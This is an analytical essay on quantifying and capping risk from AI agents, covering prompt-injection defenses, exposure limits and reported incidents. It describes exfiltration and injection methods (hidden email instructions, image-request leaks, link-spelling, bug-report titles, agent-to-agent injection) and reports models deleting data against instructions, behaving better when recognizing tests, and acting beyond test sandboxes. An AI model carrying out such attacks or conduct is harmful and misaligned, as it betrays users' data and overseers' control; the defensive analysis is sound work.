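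Failure rates have the same problem, because people are often unsure of them by orders of magnitude. Suppose the company's best guess is that the agent wipes the database once in ten million tasks, but it thinks once in a million and once in 100 million are just as likely. The average of the three rates is 3.7 in ten million. The chance of at least one wipe in a year, averaged over the three rates, is about 25%, compared with 9.5% for the best guess alone.

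Uncertainty about growth can turn a thin tail into a fat one. Taleb and colleagues consider a quantity that grows as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t is the time it has to grow. If r has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, then

P(e^(rt) > x) = P(r > ln(x)/t) = x^(−λ/t),

which is a power law with α = λ/t. They had deaths in a pandemic in mind, but the formula also fits a database error that other programs copy from record to record. If the error spreads at an average rate of 0.5 a day, λ is 2. When staff notice the error after one day, the number of damaged records has an α of 2. When they take two days, α is 1, and the mean is infinite except that the error eventually runs out of records to damage.

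A risk report that gives a single value for α or a failure rate, without a range, has probably left out this uncertainty. The company can recalculate the result with the worst value the data allow. If the result changes severalfold, the worst value matters more to the decision than the best estimate.

### Wrong models

A range of parameter values doesn't help if the whole calculation rests on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their result holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is

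P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) · P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) · P(flawed).

In one example, experts report a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's total estimate of the risk is therefore about one in a million, or 1,000 times the reported figure. That total would hardly change if the experts refined their result to one in a trillion.

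Serious flaws in published papers are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

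The mistake can lie in the calculations, in the model or in the theory behind it. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of the RHIC, a particle collider in the United States, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of a certain disaster below 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere.

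When a risk estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it raises the overall estimate, because nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an exception, a lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and nobody should raise that estimate to allow for a misunderstanding of lotteries, because a misunderstanding gives no reason to think Bob is more likely to win than anyone else. The size of the correction therefore depends on the probability one would assign without the calculation. That probability is also the hardest number to find, and Ord and colleagues chose theirs only as an illustration. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed report were one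 in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible. Suppose an engineer reads the agent's list of permissions and concludes that it can't delete the database. If there is a 1% chance that the engineer overlooked a permission, and an agent with that permission has a 9.5% chance of deleting the database in a year, the overall yearly chance is about 0.1%. The check has reduced the risk by a factor of 100 but hasn't eliminated it.

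A second check reduces the chance of an undetected mistake, provided that it doesn't share a cause of failure with the first. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A reader should be most suspicious when a stated probability is far lower than the rate at which people make mistakes in such calculations, especially if nobody else has repeated the work.

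### Tests that differ from use

Tests on last year's emails can underestimate how often the agent will fail on next year's. Suppose the agent handles a million emails a year and wrongly deletes a record once in a million ordinary tasks. Next year the company launches a subscription service, and 1% of emails ask about canceling it. If the agent wrongly deletes a record in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks, the company should expect about 11 deletions a year instead of one, with ten of them caused by the cancellation emails.

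A change in the mix of tasks can also lower the failure rate, so this error can go either way. Attackers push it towards underestimation, because they look for whatever the tests missed. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. Last year's emails contain only the attacks that people thought worth trying then. If the agent gains access to payments, more people will attack it, and they will keep using the wordings that work.

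Some models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models that write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they wrote this. If a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the true one. After n tests without a failure, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 30/n on the true rate instead of 3/n. If the model recognizes every test and always behaves well in them, passing any number of tests provides no evidence about its behavior in use.

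The company can check for this by asking a model to tell test tasks from real ones. A model did no better than chance on OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, which is reassuring, though another model might notice a difference that the first one missed. The company can also compare the rates of common failures in tests with those in the first weeks of use. If the tests misjudged the rate of a daily failure by a factor of 20, as OpenAI's simulation did with "calculator hacking", nobody should rely on them to estimate the rate of a failure that happens once a year.

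### Records of survivors

Surveys underestimate ruinous failures because companies that have closed rarely answer them. Suppose 1,000 companies start using agents, and each has a 1 in 20 chance per year of a failure that ruins it. After ten years, about 600 are left. An insurer asks them whether an agent has ever ruined them, and all answer no. The insurer now has 6,000 company-years without a ruinous failure. By the rule of three, it concludes with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 2,000, when the true figure is 1 in 20.

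A milder version of this error affects estimates of loss size. If losses above $10 million close a company and its records disappear, the insurer sees only smaller losses. At α = 1.15 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the average of those smaller losses is about a quarter below the true average, however many records the insurer collects.

The insurer can avoid both errors by starting from a list of the companies that existed ten years ago and finding out what happened to each. More generally, anyone who uses a record of past losses should ask whether the record would still exist if the worst had happened.

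A company can treat its own survival as evidence of safety, since its staff could have observed the failure if it had occurred. But the evidence is weak, because a company with a 5% yearly risk of such a failure still has a 60% chance of surviving for ten years.

Survival is not evidence of safety when failure would leave nobody to observe it. Ord and colleagues describe how this problem affected the safety case for particle colliders. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because high-energy particles from space constantly cause similar collisions and the Earth is still here. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that every observer lives on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then, the RHIC collider had been running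 for five years with a safety case that relied on the flawed argument.

The same objection weakens the argument in *The Precautionary Principle* that natural variations have practically no chance of ending life, because the Earth has survived them for three billion years.

### Learning from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience often give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this on 100 students. Half of them read the odds of each gamble. The others could press two unlabeled buttons as often as they liked to sample the results of each before choosing one for real money.

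One choice resembled buying insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Among students who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled the buttons.

Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times in all before choosing, and on average 78% of them saw the rare result less often than expected from its probability. Hertwig and colleagues calculated what would happen if 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a source in which the rare result has a 10% chance. On average, 392 would see it fewer than the expected two times, 285 would see it exactly twice, and 323 would see it more often. Most people who underestimate a risk this way have reasoned correctly from what they saw.

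Only 25 students made each choice under each condition, but later work supports the result. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices based on descriptions and on experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, in the direction that Hertwig and colleagues had found. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and, by the same measure, nearly disappeared when both were risky. In 36% of trials where people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained in cases with practically no sampling error.

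"Rare" in these experiments meant a probability of 20% or less, which is very common compared with a database wipe. The gap grew as events became rarer, at least when one option was safe, and the effect of small samples must be stronger for much rarer failures. Suppose an employee approves the agent's 50,000 database changes a year, and one in 10,000 would do serious harm. In about two months out of three, the employee would see no harmful changes, so it would be natural to start approving changes without reading them.

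Asking the employee for a probability may not reveal the problem. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites studies in which people overestimated how often they had met a rare event, but still gave it too little weight when they made a choice. The employee's actions are better evidence, so the company could occasionally insert a change that looks harmful but has no real effect, and see whether the employee stops it.

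### Accepting near misses

Organizations can learn the wrong lesson from success too. In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the violation becomes normal practice. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to accept the damage. The program had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last flight, which is only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 12% per flight.

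*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let language models take consequential actions based on untrusted text. Because this usually goes well, they relax their precautions or stop having people review the actions. They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

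This argument rests on analogy, not measurement. Willison notes that there had been no headline-making case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and worries that nobody will care about the danger until there is one. The lack of such cases could mean that attacks are harder or less profitable than critics think, or that companies have been lucky so far, and Willison's post doesn't establish which.

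The company can learn more from its near misses than from its lack of losses. Suppose the employee who approves database changes has stopped nine wrongful deletions in a year and missed none, so the company has recorded no losses. If the employee catches 90% of wrongful deletions, nine catches suggest that the agent attempted about ten, and that one would usually get through. If the company now drops the approval step because "nothing has ever gone wrong", it should expect about ten wrongful deletions a year. It is a warning sign if a company records such catches only as successes and never as failures of the agent.

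### Evidence that people overstate small probabilities

A large body of research suggests that when experimenters state the odds, people tend to make the opposite error, choosing as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig and colleagues offered students a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who had sampled the buttons.

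Prediction markets show a similar pattern with real money. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, an American exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. Buyers who pay 5 cents need to win about 5% of the time to break even, before fees. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate of loss, a 5-cent contract would pay out only about 2% of the time. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities could reproduce the pattern. Bürgi and colleagues also found some evidence that the bias is shrinking.

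*Time preference effects in forecasting (2026)* found that forecasters' predictions were slightly too close to 50%, which makes unlikely events look too likely. For one large class of events, though, the forecasts matched the outcomes very well overall. The paper also conjectures that judgments of low probabilities are too high in general.

The record on unusual questions is more mixed. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had been settled. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual results an average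 probability of 9.7%.

On the other hand, individual forecasters in the whole set did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The four AI results are also closer to one surprise than to four, since faster progress in AI would raise all the scores together. The tournament therefore shows that forecasters can badly underestimate change in a fast-moving field, such as the one the company's agent belongs to, but not that they generally underestimate unlikely events.

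### Taleb's reply

Taleb objects that this research scores people's probability estimates, when what matters is the loss. People who give a high probability for floods or botulism in a survey may be allowing for how bad such events can be. Multiplying the probability by α/(α − 1), which is 11 at α = 1.1, would make that allowance. Someone who gives a 1 in 1,000 risk a probability of 1 in 100 may therefore have a better idea of the expected loss than the psychologist who corrects them.

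The reply is right that a company needs to know its expected loss. Suppose its staff overestimate the chance of a loss above $100,000 by a factor of three, then multiply that probability by $100,000 to get the expected loss. At α = 1.15, the average loss above $100,000 is about $770,000, so they still underestimate the expected loss by more than half. As Taleb writes, a person can overestimate a probability and still underestimate the payoff.

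Taleb also points out that the Brier score barely registers errors in very small probabilities. If an event has a one in a million chance and a forecaster says 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for the error is about 0.000001. The penalty for saying 52% for a fair coin is 400 times as large. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters (2025)* gives an example with 50 questions about even chances and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly, but has no special knowledge of the others, improves the average score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. Perfect foresight on only the other 50 questions would lower it to 0.024. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of skill with rare events.

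But the reply doesn't explain the overestimates. A Kalshi contract pays exactly $1, so traders who pay too much for a long shot can't be allowing for the size of the payoff. The same is true of laboratory gambles with stated prizes. Taleb accepts that those results are robust under experimental conditions, but he objects to applying them to real risks, whose losses have no fixed size.

Taleb's explanation of the surveys is possible, but he gives no evidence that people reason that way. It also fits only half of the pattern he quotes from the psychologists, who found that people overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones. If losses from common dangers were also fat-tailed, allowing for severity would raise the figures for those dangers too. At α = 1.1, Taleb's corrected figure for an event with a 10% chance is 110%, which can't be a probability. If people need to allow for severity,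 it is clearer to state the probability and the expected loss separately.

Both errors can occur in the same company. A manager who has just read about an agent that deleted another firm's database may overestimate the chance of it happening again, while an employee who has watched the company's own agent work for a year may underestimate it. The company's estimate may therefore depend on which of them it asks.

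The research on overestimation also covers only events that somebody has thought to ask about, for which forecasters may say 3% when they should say 1%. If nobody at the company has imagined that the agent could email an administrator and ask them to delete the backups, the company has in effect given that failure a probability of zero.

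## Designing a language model system to remove or cap exposure

Removing a path to a harm, capping how much is at stake, and limiting the number of chances for the harm to occur all work even if the company doesn't know the exact failure rate. But each makes the agent less useful, so the company has to know what it is giving up.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection works because the language model behind an agent receives the company's instructions, a customer's email and the results of a database search as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell which instructions come from the company. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with an older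 attack that slips commands into database queries.

According to Willison, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge the source of a text partly by its style. When the researchers rewrote attacks to look less like a model's own reasoning, with little change in meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The company's agent has all three, because it can read the customer database, anyone can email it, and it sends replies. An attacker could email it and ask for other customers' addresses.

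Vendors of filters often claim to stop 95% of attacks. Willison considers even 99% a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If 1% of wordings get through and an attacker tries 300 at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer tries. Willison therefore recommends removing one of the three abilities, so that no wording can complete the theft.

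Recent models can be much harder to fool than this. In a public challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1 in 2,000. But that bound applies to the people who took part, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

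The easiest ability to remove is usually sending data out. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing network requests, and the company's security chief acknowledges that this reduces functionality. An agent that answers customers' emails has to reply, though, and the attacker may be a customer. The business using the agent could instead limit the private data it can access. If a program verifies who sent each email and opens only that customer's record, attackers can obtain only their own data. The agent could then no longer help someone who ordered through a relative's account, so staff would have to answer those emails.

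### The Rule of Two

Stealing data requires a way to send it out, but destroying data doesn't. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader list. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved them.

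The first two options would leave the company's agent with little to do, since its job is to answer strangers' questions about their accounts. Under the third option, the agent could prepare each database change and an employee could approve it. Approving 50,000 changes a year at one minute each would take about 830 hours, roughly half of one employee's working time.

Requiring staff approval may also provide less protection than it seems to. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one of its normal permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If the company's staff did no better, they would stop about one harmful change in seven. A program that rejects every change outside the sender's own record isn't subject to fatigue, but it can't check whether a permitted change makes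 sense.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent that reads messages only from trusted staff satisfies the rule, but it could still misread one of those messages and wipe the database.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the strict principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

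| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that are not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Reacting to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the answer |
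| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the data | Steps that the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that respond to the wording of the message |

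A fixed plan protects against instructions in data that the agent reads later, but not against instructions in the request itself, which is the untrusted text in the company's case. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the action selector and context minimization.

The company could have the model read each email and choose between sending an order status, changing a delivery address and passing the email to a clerk. An ordinary program would carry out the choice on the sender's own record. An instruction hidden in an email could cause a wrong choice, but it couldn't wipe the database because none of the three actions does that. The clerks' workload depends on how many emails the first two actions can't handle. If one in ten goes to a clerk and takes five minutes, the clerks spend about 8,300 hours a year on them.

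### CaMeL and its measured cost

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual model with a written program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a program to fulfill it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action. For example, a rule might forbid sending a customer's data to anyone but that customer.

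Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much this reduces an agent's usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegates work to several others.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

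The loss averaged 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. A loss of 13.4 points would mean 134,000 more failed tasks a year for the company, though CaMeL may be better suited to answering email than to industrial maintenance.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. If a search reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps in its program. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program used that data. A company that adopted CaMeL to stop attacks could therefore see more such mistakes, like changes to the record of a customer with a similar name.

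The researchers also ran 949 attacks against each model in a second set of tasks. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been vulnerable to 36.1% and 24.6% of the attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The reason to use CaMeL with a recent model is therefore to protect against attacks that the test did not include, especially those that people adapt to the model.

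The attacks that still worked exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent summarized the data and passed the summary to a second agent as part of a request. The second agent treated the hidden instruction as its own and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent was running CaMeL. A separate channel for untrusted data stopped all the attacks but lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

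These experiments used no security rules about who may receive which data, so a company that adds them may find that the system completes fewer tasks. But without such rules, the fixed program leaves gaps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a hidden instruction can't add an action to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong or copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Even rules that track data can miss information revealed by the program's choice of action. For example, if the program sends one kind of reply when a bill is overdue and another when it isn't, an attacker might learn who owes money.

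### The case for engineering tolerances

An article in *The Economist* recommended treating AI more like bridge building. Victorian engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built structures stronger than they expected to need. Willison mostly agrees that people who build on unpredictable models should think in terms of tolerances and redundancy, but he rejects this approach for security.

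If two checks each independently miss 1% of the agent's accidental mistakes, only 1 in 10,000 of those mistakes gets past both. But an attacker looks for a wording that passes both checks, so the second check may add much less protection against attacks.

Removing an ability can also fail. Anthropic let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to stop hidden instructions from making it put private data into an address on an attacker's site. But Willison reports that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

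The argument for redundancy therefore also applies to removing paths. The company should assume that it has missed a path and limit how much damage the agent could do through it.

### Capping the stake

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the company's agent, this is currently the loss of the whole database.

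Narrow permissions, such as access to one customer's record at a time, reduce exposure the most. A program can enforce them by issuing each task a credential that expires within minutes, but an employee then has to handle any request that involves two accounts.

Spending limits need a total as well as a limit on each payment. An agent limited to $100 per refund could still make thousands of refunds. A daily limit of $2,000 caps the yearly total at $730,000, although some customers would have to wait on busy days. A limit on payments may not cap what the company owes. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices renews a subscription that is about to lapse. The payment is within the agent's limit, but the agent has also committed its employer to a contract.

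A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can reach. It works well for tasks that need no network access, such as reading attachments. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, a hidden instruction can still make the model send private data out in a plausible message.

Backups cap the loss from deletion only if the agent can't alter them. With hourly backups, the company would lose at most an hour of changes when it restored the database, including about six by the agent on average. The company also has to practice restoring backups and keep older copies in case nobody notices a corrupted record for weeks. This takes storage and staff time but doesn't make the agent less useful to customers.

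A delay gives people time to undo a mistake. For example, the agent could mark a record as deleted, and a separate program could erase it 30 days later. But customers who want their data erased would have to wait. Delays and backups can't undo a leak, because the company can't take back information that a stranger has read.

### How a cap reduces the importance of the tail index

Suppose these measures limit the loss from one mistaken database change to $100,000. Losses below the limit still follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1,000, and any failure that would have cost more now costs exactly $100,000. The capped mean is the smallest loss plus the area under the survival function between $1,000 and $100,000:

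capped mean = $1,000 + ∫ S(x) dx = $1,000 × (α − 100^(1−α))/(α − 1),

where 100 is the ratio of the cap to the smallest loss. (At α = 1, the result is $1,000 × (1 + ln 100).)

| α | Mean without a cap | Mean with a $100,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $4,300 | $3,500 |
| 1.15 | $7,700 | $4,300 |
| 1.05 | $21,000 | $5,100 |
| 1 | Infinite | $5,600 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | $6,800 |

As α falls from 1.3 to 1.05, the mean loss grows almost fivefold without a cap but by less than half with one. Fewer than 1% of failures reach the cap at either value, so a small number of huge losses accounts for most of the difference. With the cap, a company that can't tell whether α is 1.3 or 1.05 can still set a reasonable budget.

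The company can also measure the capped mean directly. At α = 1.05, the average of 1,000 capped losses has a 95% margin of error of about $700, so one year of records is enough. Without the cap, the company could never record enough losses to measure the mean that precisely.

The cap's value still depends heavily on α. With 1,000 failures a year, it saves about $840,000 a year at α = 1.3 and $15.9 million at α = 1.05. If the cap costs $500,000 a year, it is worth buying at either value, so the company doesn't have to settle which is right.

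This assumes that the cap holds. Suppose the backups fail to restore the data in one case out of 20, regardless of the size of the loss. At α = 1.05, the mean loss rises only from $5,100 to $5,900. But at α = 1 or below, it becomes infinite again, because a twentieth of an infinite mean is still infinite. Testing the backups may therefore be more useful than further work on estimating α.

### Limiting the occasions

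A cap on each loss doesn't prevent many losses at once. Suppose an update makes the agent corrupt one record in every 100 tasks, and staff take three days to notice. If the updated agent handles all the email, it corrupts about 82 records in that time. If the company first gives it 1% of the email and leaves the rest to the old version, it probably corrupts only one.

This kind of staged release delays the benefits of the update and catches only common faults. A month at 1% covers about 830 emails. By the rule of three, a month without failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 280, so it can't rule out a database wipe that happens once in ten million tasks.

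The company can also let the agent act on its own less often. If a web form where customers change their own addresses replaced half of the agent's 50,000 database changes, the agent would have half as many chances to make a mistaken change. Customers would lose the convenience of asking by email. For the remaining changes, a program could stop the agent after 50 in an hour and alert an employee. A fault that would have altered every record would then stop at 50, but a busy hour could also trigger the limit.

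Using two models can prevent one fault from affecting everyone. Suppose each of a company's models has a 1% yearly chance of a faulty update that corrupts the records of every customer that model serves. With one model, the company has a 1% chance of losing all its records. With two models that fail independently and serve half the customers each, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, so the change is worthwhile mainly if the company could survive losing half its records. The company also has to test and maintain two systems. A second model may even increase the risk from an attacker, who can try both and needs only one to fail.

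### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In the Replit case of 2025, described earlier, the user told the agent to make no changes, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. If its account had lacked permission to change the production database, the agent could not have deleted the data through that account, but it could still have worked on a copy. This restriction would have had little downside, except that someone would have had to approve each transfer from the copy to the production system.

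In January 2026, Willison described a leak in the AI assistant of Superhuman, an email program. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. The program allowed images to load from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which saves data contained in a request, so a request for an image could submit the emails' contents to the form. Blocking outside images would have prevented this, but messages would have been plainer. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the problem.

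Cline, which makes a coding assistant, had an agent that sorted public bug reports and could run commands. The agent had no direct access to the credentials for publishing new versions of the software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the program that did. The researcher Adnan Khan found that the title of a bug report could make the agent install software that planted files there to steal the credentials. Cline did not act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of its product. The altered version installed another AI agent but did nothing more dangerous. An agent that sorts bug reports has little need to run commands, so Cline could have removed that ability without making the agent much less useful.

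Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts in 2026 simply by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to new email addresses, which hardly counts as prompt injection. The chatbot took requests from strangers, had access to accounts and could change them. Under the Rule of Two, which Meta had published seven months earlier, it should not have been working without supervision. Delaying each change and warning the old address would have given owners time to object, but people who had really lost access to their accounts would have had to wait.

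### Withholding a whole model

AI developers face the same choices with entire models. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this claim for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

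Limited capability, like a missing path, protects people however badly a model behaves, because the model can't cause a catastrophe that is beyond its abilities. But this protection weakens as developers make models more capable, even if the models' permissions stay the same. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

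A developer can withhold a model it considers too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. If they did, the public couldn't use those models directly, although Mills notes that the companies could still offer products based on them.

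Withholding a model prevents harm from public use, but the developer's own staff may still run it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from internal use for two of the kinds of misalignment it considers.

A failure can also do more damage inside the company, where a model may have access to the code and computers used to build its successors. Suppose internal use makes up 1% of a model's tasks, and a failure there does 1,000 times as much damage on average as one outside. If failures are equally likely on every task, withholding the model from outside users removes only about 9% of the expected loss.

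Models have also affected outsiders during tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on, as was then standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In one run, according to Willison, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. It no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

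In four other incidents, the testers believed they had removed the path. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A tester can check for this error without estimating how a model will behave. Before the exercise, the tester can run a program inside the test environment that tries to reach an outside address, and start only if the attempt fails.

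## Lowering the probability of failure with training, filters and repeated checks

The company can't block every way an agent could cause harm. An agent that answers customers has to be able to write to them, so it can always send them false or dangerous advice. The company can still make such a failure less likely by changing how the model is trained, or by checking what it writes before anyone receives it.

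### Training on the worst outcomes

Developers usually train a model to score well on average, so a small improvement in ordinary replies can raise that score more than a large improvement in rare harmful ones. Suppose 99% of the agent's replies do 1 unit of harm, such as wasting a customer's time, and the other 1% do 50 units. The average is 1.49. Halving the harm of the ordinary replies lowers the average to about 1.0, while halving the harm of the worst 1% lowers it only to 1.24. A developer who looks only at the average would therefore choose to improve the ordinary replies.

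The alternative is to train on conditional value at risk (also called expected shortfall), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models by training on the lowest-scoring answers. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a model with only 70 million parameters, which had to continue texts without becoming toxic. A classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

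| Model | Average toxicity of the worst 20% | Of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 |

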